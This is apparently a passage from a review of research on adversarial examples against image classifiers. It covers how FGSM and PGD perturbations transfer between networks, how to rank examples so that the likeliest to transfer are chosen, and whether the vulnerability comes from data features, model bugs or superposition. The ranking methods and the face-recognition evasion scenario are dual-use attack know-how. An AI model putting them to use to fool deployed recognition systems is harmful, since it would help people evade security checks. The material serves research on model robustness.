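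Unequal test conditions have also made some new attacks look better than they are. Wang and colleagues found that several later methods did not beat VMI-FGSM, an older attack that adjusts momentum with gradients from nearby points. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) likewise compared more than 30 attacks under the same conditions. For FGSM and PGD, the number of steps alone is a poor guide to transfer. A claim that one-step examples transfer better is incomplete without the step size, the budget and the networks.

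### One hundred perturbations of the same image

Average transfer rates do not show whether a particular example will work. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) studied individual examples by making 100 from each source image and trying each on 100 target networks. The targets had the same design and training data as the surrogate and differed from it only in their random starting weights.

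They used a modified version of HopSkipJump, an attack that moves along the decision boundary, rather than FGSM or PGD. It starts with the source image and an image from another class, finds the point between them where the network's predicted class changes, and then searches for boundary points closer to the source image. Using a different second image leads to a different perturbation of the same source image.

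An example's transfer rate is the share of the 100 targets that it fooled. The table gives the mean rate, the standard deviation among perturbations of the same image (averaged over images), and the standard deviation among all examples. The figures are for untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counts. The targets in the last row were random forests, which classify by combining the votes of many decision trees.

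| Source images and targets | Mean transfer rate | Spread within an image | Spread overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MNIST images, networks | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 100 CIFAR-10 images, networks | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| MNIST, random forests | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

On MNIST, transfer rates depended far more on the source image than on the perturbation. Differences between perturbations of the same image made up about 1% of the variance in transfer rates on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10, according to a rough estimate from squaring the standard deviations. These shares are lower limits, because squaring an average standard deviation understates the average variance. An attacker with a poor MNIST image would therefore gain little by trying another of these perturbations, though it might help with a CIFAR-10 image.

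Which examples transferred best also depended on the kind of target model. An example's transfer rate on the MNIST networks had a correlation of only 0.24 with its rate on the random forests. Many examples that failed on almost every network still fooled most of the forests.

#### Two surrogates with different random starts

Katzir and Elovici then trained two CIFAR-10 surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights. They attacked the same images on both with identical settings and tried each resulting pair of examples on 100 target models. The two examples in a pair had the same outcome in 80% of untargeted cases. When the researchers left out examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%.

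The lower figure can't be compared with a coin toss, because leaving out joint failures removes only agreements. For both percentages to hold, the exclusion must have removed about 73 of every 100 outcomes. Of the remaining 27, the surrogates agreed on about 7 and disagreed on about 20. If the 7 were all joint successes, kappa would be roughly 0.3, which is well above chance but far from close agreement.

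The experiment shows that an attacker's results depend on chance differences in how the surrogate was trained. It does not measure how well anyone could predict whether a given example would fool another model, because the two examples in each pair were different pictures.

### Predictable rates and unpredictable outcomes

A source image can strongly affect the transfer rate while the result on a single target remains uncertain. Suppose that every perturbation of one image fools 50 of the 100 targets. The image then fixes the rate, but each perturbation still has only a 50% chance of fooling a target picked at random. The outcome would be predictable only if the rate were close to 0 or 1.

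The published figures make it possible to estimate how much uncertainty of this kind remained. Let $\tau$ be an example's transfer rate and $\bar\tau$ the mean over all examples. The variance of a single outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, splits into two parts:

$$\bar\tau(1-\bar\tau) = \operatorname{Var}(\tau) + \operatorname{mean}\big[\tau(1-\tau)\big]$$

The first part comes from differences between examples. The second remains even for someone who knows every example's exact transfer rate.

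| Dataset | Variance of outcomes | From differences in rate | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.074 | 0.032 | 0.041 (56%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.028 (12%) |

On MNIST, more than half of the variance would remain. Always predicting failure would be right in 92% of cases, but it would not help an attacker find an example that works.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the spread of 0.45 is close to the largest possible for a mean of 0.36, so most examples must have fooled either nearly all the targets or nearly none. Anyone who knew the share of targets each example fooled could have predicted at least 94% of the outcomes. This seems to conflict with Katzir and Elovici's conclusion that prediction is practically impossible even for an attacker who knows the target's design and training data. Such an attacker could train several copies of the target and use them to estimate each example's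 share. The calculation relies on two rounded averages, so it would be worth checking against the individual outcomes.

#### How much of a threat transfer is

Katzir and Elovici argue that transferred examples pose little danger when the attacker must not fail. Their example is someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be too low. The MNIST results support this argument, since very few images had an average transfer rate of 0.8 or more.

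The argument does not cover attackers who can try repeatedly or who need only some of their images to work, because a good average is enough for them. The transfer rates in these experiments, which used HopSkipJump, may also be lower than those of FGSM or PGD examples at common budgets. HopSkipJump's examples lie very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so a target with a slightly different boundary can classify them correctly. FGSM and PGD use a fixed budget and often go well past the boundary, and Kurakin and colleagues found that the extra distance helps examples transfer.

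### Choosing the examples most likely to transfer

An attacker can also test examples on other networks before using them. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) developed a way to do this in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. Elovici co-wrote both this paper and the more sceptical one.

Their method makes an example on one surrogate and then shows it to several others. If $p_j(y \mid x')$ is the probability that network $j$ gives to the correct class of the altered image $x'$, the example's score is

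$$S(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(1 - p_j(y \mid x')\big)$$

A high score means the $n$ networks have, on average, little confidence in the correct class. Counting the networks an example fools would be simpler but would leave many ties. Levy and colleagues ranked examples with three networks, whose designs generally differed from both the surrogate's and the target's. They left out images that were misclassified before the attack.

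The table gives the lowest and highest transfer rates among 25 pairs of surrogate and target models tested on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The average over all images is available only for PGD.

| Examples used | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 20–60% | not reported |
| Highest-scoring 20% | 75–98% | 76–100% |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 93–100% | 95–100% |

Ranking therefore raised the success rate, which was below half on most pairs, to almost every case. In the highest-scoring fifth, FGSM examples transferred more often than PGD examples on all 25 pairs. Levy and colleagues suggest, much as Kurakin and colleagues did, that many small steps exploit features found only in the surrogate. But each attack had its own ranking, so the selected FGSM and PGD examples may come from different source images.

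Information from the original image was much less useful. The researchers tried ranking images by the surrogate's confidence in the unaltered image and by how much random noise changed that confidence. These rankings helped in only 45 of 100 combinations of networks, and only for choosing the single best image. Levy and colleagues cite an earlier finding that images transfer better if the target's output on them is sensitive to noise, but an attacker with no access to the target cannot measure that sensitivity.

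Ranking is also limited by how many transferable examples exist. On a small set of road signs, only 1% of examples transferred between one pair of networks. Among the top 5% of the ranking, 20% transferred, the most a perfect ranking could have achieved.

#### When the attacker cannot choose the image

The airport example is harder because the attacker has to use a particular face. Levy and colleagues tested a version of this problem with 100 images per dataset. They ran PGD 27 times on each image, varying the random start, step size and number of steps, and kept the perturbation with the highest score.

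They then reported results for the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of the images. On ImageNet, the top 5% transferred in 80–100% of cases, but that group contained only five images. The figures also combine the benefit of choosing a perturbation with the benefit of choosing an image, and the airport attacker can't choose the image.

The PGD settings also varied between runs. With 10 to 20 steps of 0.1/255 to 0.3/255, the most that a run could change a pixel ranged from 1/255 to 6/255. The ranking may therefore have favoured runs that could make larger changes. A better test would hold the settings constant and change only the random start.

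The two papers are compatible because they differ in how much choice the attacker has. An attacker who can choose from thousands of images can find a few that are very likely to work, while one who must use a particular image may find that none of its perturbations transfers reliably. Testing on several other networks can show in advance which examples are likely to transfer, but only if those networks resemble the target closely enough. The weak correlation between neural networks and random forests suggests that such tests are less reliable when the models differ.

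### Joint success as a predictor

There appears to be no published test of whether success under both FGSM and PGD predicts transfer. Levy and colleagues ran both attacks but ranked the examples from each separately and did not use joint success as a score.

The figures from Kurakin and colleagues give indirect evidence on this question. The surrogate already misclassified 22% of the images. If those stayed misclassified, FGSM newly fooled the surrogate on about 44% of all images and failed on the other 34%. Of the images that newly fooled the surrogate, 54% also caused errors on the target. The paper doesn't give the rate for FGSM's failures, but its totals imply a rate between about 15% and 27% if 80% to 100% of the images that the surrogate originally got wrong also caused errors on the target.

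Success with FGSM on the surrogate was therefore probably a useful sign that an image would also fool the target. The iterative attack usually succeeds wherever FGSM does, at least when nothing is masking the gradient, so most of the images that succeeded with FGSM probably succeeded with both attacks. The target may have misclassified some of these images even before the attack, which would exaggerate the difference.

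However, joint success is far from guaranteed. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) attacked several kinds of CIFAR-10 network at a budget of about 8/255. On BiT-M-R50, a ResNet first trained on a very large image collection, FGSM fooled the network on 34% of the images and PGD on all of them, so both succeeded on 34%. They also tried FGSM, PGD and momentum examples from this network on ViT-L-16, a vision transformer, and the most successful of the three attacks transferred in only 5.7% of cases.

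At most about 17% of the images on which both attacks succeeded (5.7 out of 34) could have produced an FGSM example that transferred, even if every transferred example came from those images. The limit is approximate because the two tests used different samples of 1,000 images. In the opposite direction, from ViT-L-16 to BiT-M-R50, the best attack transferred in 42.5% of cases. Whether an example transfers clearly depends on the pair of networks, and a test on the surrogate alone cannot account for that.

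Levy and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to settle the question. For each surrogate, a researcher would separate the images on which both attacks succeed from those on which only PGD succeeds, then compare how often the PGD examples from the two groups transfer. Using PGD examples in both groups would keep the attack constant, and matching the images by score margin would show whether FGSM's success helps predict transfer beyond what the surrogate's confidence already predicts. Even a modest improvement in prediction could help an attacker, since FGSM needs only one more gradient computation, while the ranking method needs several more trained networks.

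## Whether shared vulnerability comes from the data or from one model

An adversarial example that fools several networks must exploit something they have in common. Networks trained on the same images may all depend on the same fragile patterns. Other examples fool only the network whose gradients produced them, which suggests a flaw specific to one training run. An image on which FGSM and PGD both succeed could be vulnerable for either reason, or both.

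### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial examples to the data. In their terms, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this stays true, on average, after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

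$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

Suppose that every pixel value of a CIFAR-10-sized image is 0.01 above some fixed level in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. A single value barely helps to tell the classes apart, but the noise in the average of all 3,072 values is only about 0.004, so the average gives the right class for 99.7% of images. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, can shift the average by three times the 0.01 signal and reverse it. Training rewards only accuracy, so nothing in it discourages a network from using such a pattern.

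To test whether networks use features like this, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training image and used PGD to alter the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image to match. To a person, every image in the new training set would look mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

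| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

The random version is weaker evidence than it looks, because a perturbation can also carry faint traces of robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. The fixed rule, under which each class always becomes the same other class, is a harder test because a network that relies on the visible object learns to give it the wrong label, and so does worse on the ordinary test images.

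If different networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features should fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. Designs that learned more from these images also tended to be fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues add that adversarial examples may also have other causes.

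### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built examples that do have another cause. The attack is PGD with an extra term, so that it lowers

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_i, x', y)$$

Here $f$ is the network under attack, $t$ is the chosen wrong class, and $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are copies trained from different random starting weights. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the copies predicting the correct class. Nakkiran used ten copies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and limited perturbations to 8/255, then tested the resulting adversarial examples on new copies that the attack had not used.

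| | Ordinary PGD | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a new copy, with the same wrong class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on relabelled examples: accuracy on the correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on relabelled examples: accuracy on the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last two rows show results from repeating the relabelling experiment with each class's label changed to the next class's. A network that learns from the visible object will label every test image as the next class, and the new network mostly did so after training on the modified examples. Nakkiran calls these examples bugs, meaning flaws of one classifier that do not reflect any pattern in the data.

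Bugs can arise even when the data has no fragile pattern. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, a simple linear rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. After the network had fit 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its prediction on almost any test image. A network stopped after one pass through the data was robust.

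Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed non-robust features were the only cause. They also pointed out that the examples that failed to transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing, as expected from their account of transfer.

The 98.6% in the first row matters most for shared vulnerability. Ordinary PGD and the modified version both succeeded on nearly every image, so most source images must have both a bug and an example that ordinary PGD would find within this budget. "Bug" therefore describes an altered image, not a source image.

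### Scoring examples with retrained copies

Nakkiran forced the attack to find bugs. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues asked how often PGD finds them without help. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged the copies' class probabilities, $\bar p$. Each adversarial example $x'$, made from a source image $x$, then received the score

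$$J = \frac{d\big(\bar p(x),\, \bar p(x')\big)}{D_{y,t}}$$

where $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $D_{y,t}$ is its average between ordinary images of the source class and the wrong class. A score of 1 means that the copies see as much difference between $x$ and $x'$ as between real pictures of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the perturbation hardly affects the copies.

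They attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with 100 steps of PGD, aimed at a chosen wrong class, and scored the successful examples. The estimates in the last column below use the network's clean accuracy of 94.1%.

| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful examples scoring below 0.05 | The same, as a share of all test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | about 14% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | about 29% |
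| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | about 10% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | about 0.1% |

Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller perturbations than non-robust features, and that PGD mostly uses non-robust features once the perturbation budget is large enough. The last column also shows that many source images must have changed category, because about 29% of the test images gave a low-scoring example at 3/255 and almost none did at 8/255, where PGD still fooled the network on nearly all the test images.

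#### Whether the score separates two kinds of weakness

A low score at a small budget could have a simpler explanation, which is that the budget is too small for the example to transfer. Suppose the surface is nearly linear, two copies have similar margins, and their gradients have a correlation of $c$. If the gradient entries follow a joint normal distribution, a sign step made on one copy lowers the other's margin by about $c$ times as much. With a minimum perturbation of $r$, the example fools the first copy when $r < \varepsilon$, but the second only when $r < c\,\varepsilon$. For an image with $r = 0.5/255$ and $c = 0.25$, the example fools only the first copy at a budget of 1/255 but both at 8/255, even though the weakness is the same.

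The score can also be small when a perturbation has a large effect on a confident copy. If a two-class copy's margin falls from 10 to 5.5, the copy is nearly halfway to misclassifying the image, but the score is only about 0.04 because the probability of the correct class stays above 99%.

A second test gives better evidence for two kinds of adversarial example. At a budget of 16/255, Crawford and colleagues made one set of examples with ordinary PGD and another with Nakkiran's extra term, which discourages transfer. They then applied small random changes like those used in training, such as flips, crops, slight rotations and colour shifts. The ordinary examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Only 3.9% of the non-transferring examples kept theirs, and 85.7% went back to the correct class. Both sets had the same budget, so the size of the allowed change cannot account for the difference.

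Nakkiran's attack still fooled the network 98.1% of the time at a budget of 16/255, so bugs still exist at large budgets, but ordinary PGD finds other perturbations instead. Crawford and colleagues suggest that PGD does this because predictive features shape the loss surface throughout training, so the gradient tends to point toward them.

#### Sharp minima

The researchers also plotted the loss for the wrong class around adversarial examples, moving each one in two random directions. High-scoring examples sat in broad minima like those around ordinary photographs, while low-scoring ones sat in sharp minima, where a slight move raised the loss steeply. That sharpness would explain why a small crop or rotation undoes a bug. However, the plots show the loss around the altered image, while FGSM's success depends on the loss between the source image and the end of its step.

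If bugs depend on sharpness, training that discourages sharpness should remove them. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights shift slightly. On a ResNet-50 trained this way, 9.2% of successful examples at 1/255 scored below 0.05, compared with 51.4% on the ordinary network. On SVHN, the share at 3/255 fell from 22.3% to zero.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) had explained SAM's modest protection differently in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*. They argued that SAM makes a network rely more on robust features, and proved this for a linear classifier with one robust feature and many weak ones. But a linear classifier has no sharp pockets, so their proof cannot show what SAM does to bugs.

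Crawford and colleagues tested the claim by measuring the smallest perturbation, computed from the copies' gradients, that fools the attacked network. Its size averaged 0.013 (about 3.3/255) with both ordinary training and SAM, and 0.051 with adversarial training. SAM therefore had not made the features the copies share harder to manipulate. It may still have made the copies more alike, which would also raise the scores.

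Adversarial training changed the mixture in another way. At 8/255, PGD fooled the adversarially trained network much less often than the ordinary one, but 26.1% of its successful examples scored below 0.05. At 16/255, the share was still 18.1%. So a sizeable minority of the examples that fool this network at common budgets look like bugs.

### Doubts about non-robust features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept the relabelling result but dispute what it means. A pattern can help a classifier without reflecting anything important about the image, as a planted backdoor pattern does. They therefore trained networks on images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using ordinary training on labels and three methods that need no labels: matching altered versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches and removing noise.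 A simple linear classifier then used what each network had learned.

On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four results for robust features was 79.1% of the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary images. The worst for non-robust features was 30.7%. Adversarial examples transferred well between different designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

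The objection limits the data explanation but doesn't refute it. Most comparisons of FGSM and PGD use classifiers trained on labels, and those classifiers still share the shortcuts. The shortcuts also appear outside the usual benchmark datasets, according to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026).

Li and colleagues' second objection concerns a training set that Ilyas and colleagues meant to contain only robust features. Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on it gave a robust network. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, Li and colleagues found almost no robustness in networks trained on such sets, and argued that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. When Crawford and colleagues ran an attack at 8/255 on a network trained on a set of this kind, only 6.4% of the successful examples scored below 0.05. They conclude that the network had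 learned non-robust features again from supposedly clean data, which suggests that bugs are not the other source.

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, generated FGSM and PGD examples on a VGG-16 and tested them on older types of classifier. These classifiers learn very differently from a VGG-16, and their only input is a count of edge directions in each small region of the image. FGSM examples lowered these classifiers' accuracy more than PGD examples did in every case. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD overfits to the network it attacks, which would mean that FGSM's changes depend more on the data than PGD's do.

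The comparison has two weaknesses. FGSM's larger changes per pixel may disturb the edges more. The classifiers had also trained on the unaltered versions of the same images, so any disturbance could lower their accuracy on pictures they had partly memorized.

### Too many features for the available dimensions

Recent work on superposition tries to explain how the data could produce a weakness inside the network. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

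$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum is the interference from the other features. If three features are spaced 120° apart in two dimensions, increasing one by 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5. Ordinary images activate few features at once, which keeps the interference small, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their effects add up.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on small artificial tasks where they could calculate the correct label after any change to the input. PGD found adversarial examples when the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, but 1,000 attempts produced none when the two numbers were equal.

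They also varied how strongly the inputs were correlated in the training data. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of adversarial examples transferred. Pairing the inputs raised this to 33%. When correlations across all the inputs allowed essentially one arrangement, 98% transferred. On this account, the data and the training run both matter, because the random start determines how features are arranged when the data allows more than one arrangement.

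The evidence from real images is less direct. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack changed the scores of classes not involved in the attack. The correlation was 0.89 when the researchers limited the last layer to two dimensions and 0.16 when they limited it to ten. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), objects that their formula for the best attack does not show that superposition is the source. In a linear network that formula is the gradient of the margin, so PGD would match it with or without superposition.

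Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In small models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They also counted the active features in an ImageNet ResNet-18 using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity into separate features.

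| Average number of active features | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Third of four later stages | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Last stage | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

FGSM disturbed the first layer more than PGD did, but its effect had nearly vanished by the last stage, where PGD almost tripled the count. Gorton and Lewis think that an iterative attack like PGD can better exploit interference that builds up from layer to layer. PGD also tends to push images much further past the decision boundary, and that alone might activate more features. Gorton and Lewis's averages do not separate out the images on which both attacks succeeded, so they can't show whether the attacks exploit different weaknesses on those images.

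Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against the simplest version of the theory. They estimated how many neurons a layer would need to represent its features without interference. Adversarial training sometimes raised this number while making the network more robust, so by this measure a network can become more robust without reducing superposition. The number tended to rise when the task was easy and the network had plenty of capacity, and to fall when the task was hard or the network was small.

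### Predictions for images fooled by both attacks

Ilyas, Nakkiran, Crawford and their colleagues did not sort images by their outcomes under FGSM and PGD, and Crawford and colleagues used only PGD. The following is therefore inference from their accounts.

| Test on images where both attacks succeed | If FGSM's example uses non-robust features | If it is a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Show it to a retrained copy | Often fools the copy | Rarely fools it |
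| Crop or rotate it slightly | Keeps the wrong label | Returns to the correct class |
| Relabel many such examples and train a new network | The network learns the real classes | The network learns nothing useful about them |

Both attacks should often be able to exploit non-robust features. For example, the pattern spread over 3,072 pixel values is linear, so one step reverses it as well as forty would. A bug in a small, sharply curved pocket should be harder for FGSM to find, because its single large step can pass over the pocket while PGD stops inside. If so, low-scoring examples should be more common among images that only PGD fools than among images that both attacks fool, and SAM should narrow the gap between the attacks.

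Published figures rule out the strongest form of this prediction, in which bugs account for most of FGSM's failures. On the ordinary ResNet-18 that Gomes trained for 100 epochs, PGD succeeded and FGSM failed on about 43% of the images at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues found that about 0.1% of PGD's successful examples scored below 0.05 at that budget. Unless the two networks differ enormously, PGD must have been reversing shared features on nearly all the images that FGSM missed. FGSM can miss non-robust features as well as bugs when the path to them is curved.

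A weakness can also be specific to one model without depending on curvature. The main artificial networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied were linear, so FGSM should succeed on nearly every example where PGD does. Yet with independent inputs, only 5% of the adversarial examples transferred, so the attacks' joint success would not show whether the weakness came from the data.

Adversarially trained networks are a better place to look for the predicted pattern. Against Kim and colleagues' PGD-trained network at 8/255, FGSM failed on at least a quarter of the images on which PGD succeeded. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a similar share of low-scoring examples, 26.1%, at the same budget. These are different networks, and there is no evidence that the two groups would contain the same images.

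To check this, a researcher would need one adversarially trained network and four retrained copies. They would run both attacks on every test image and compute the score for PGD's examples in the "both" and "only PGD" groups. Each comparison should match images by minimum perturbation. Otherwise, "only PGD" images could score lower only because they are further from the boundary.
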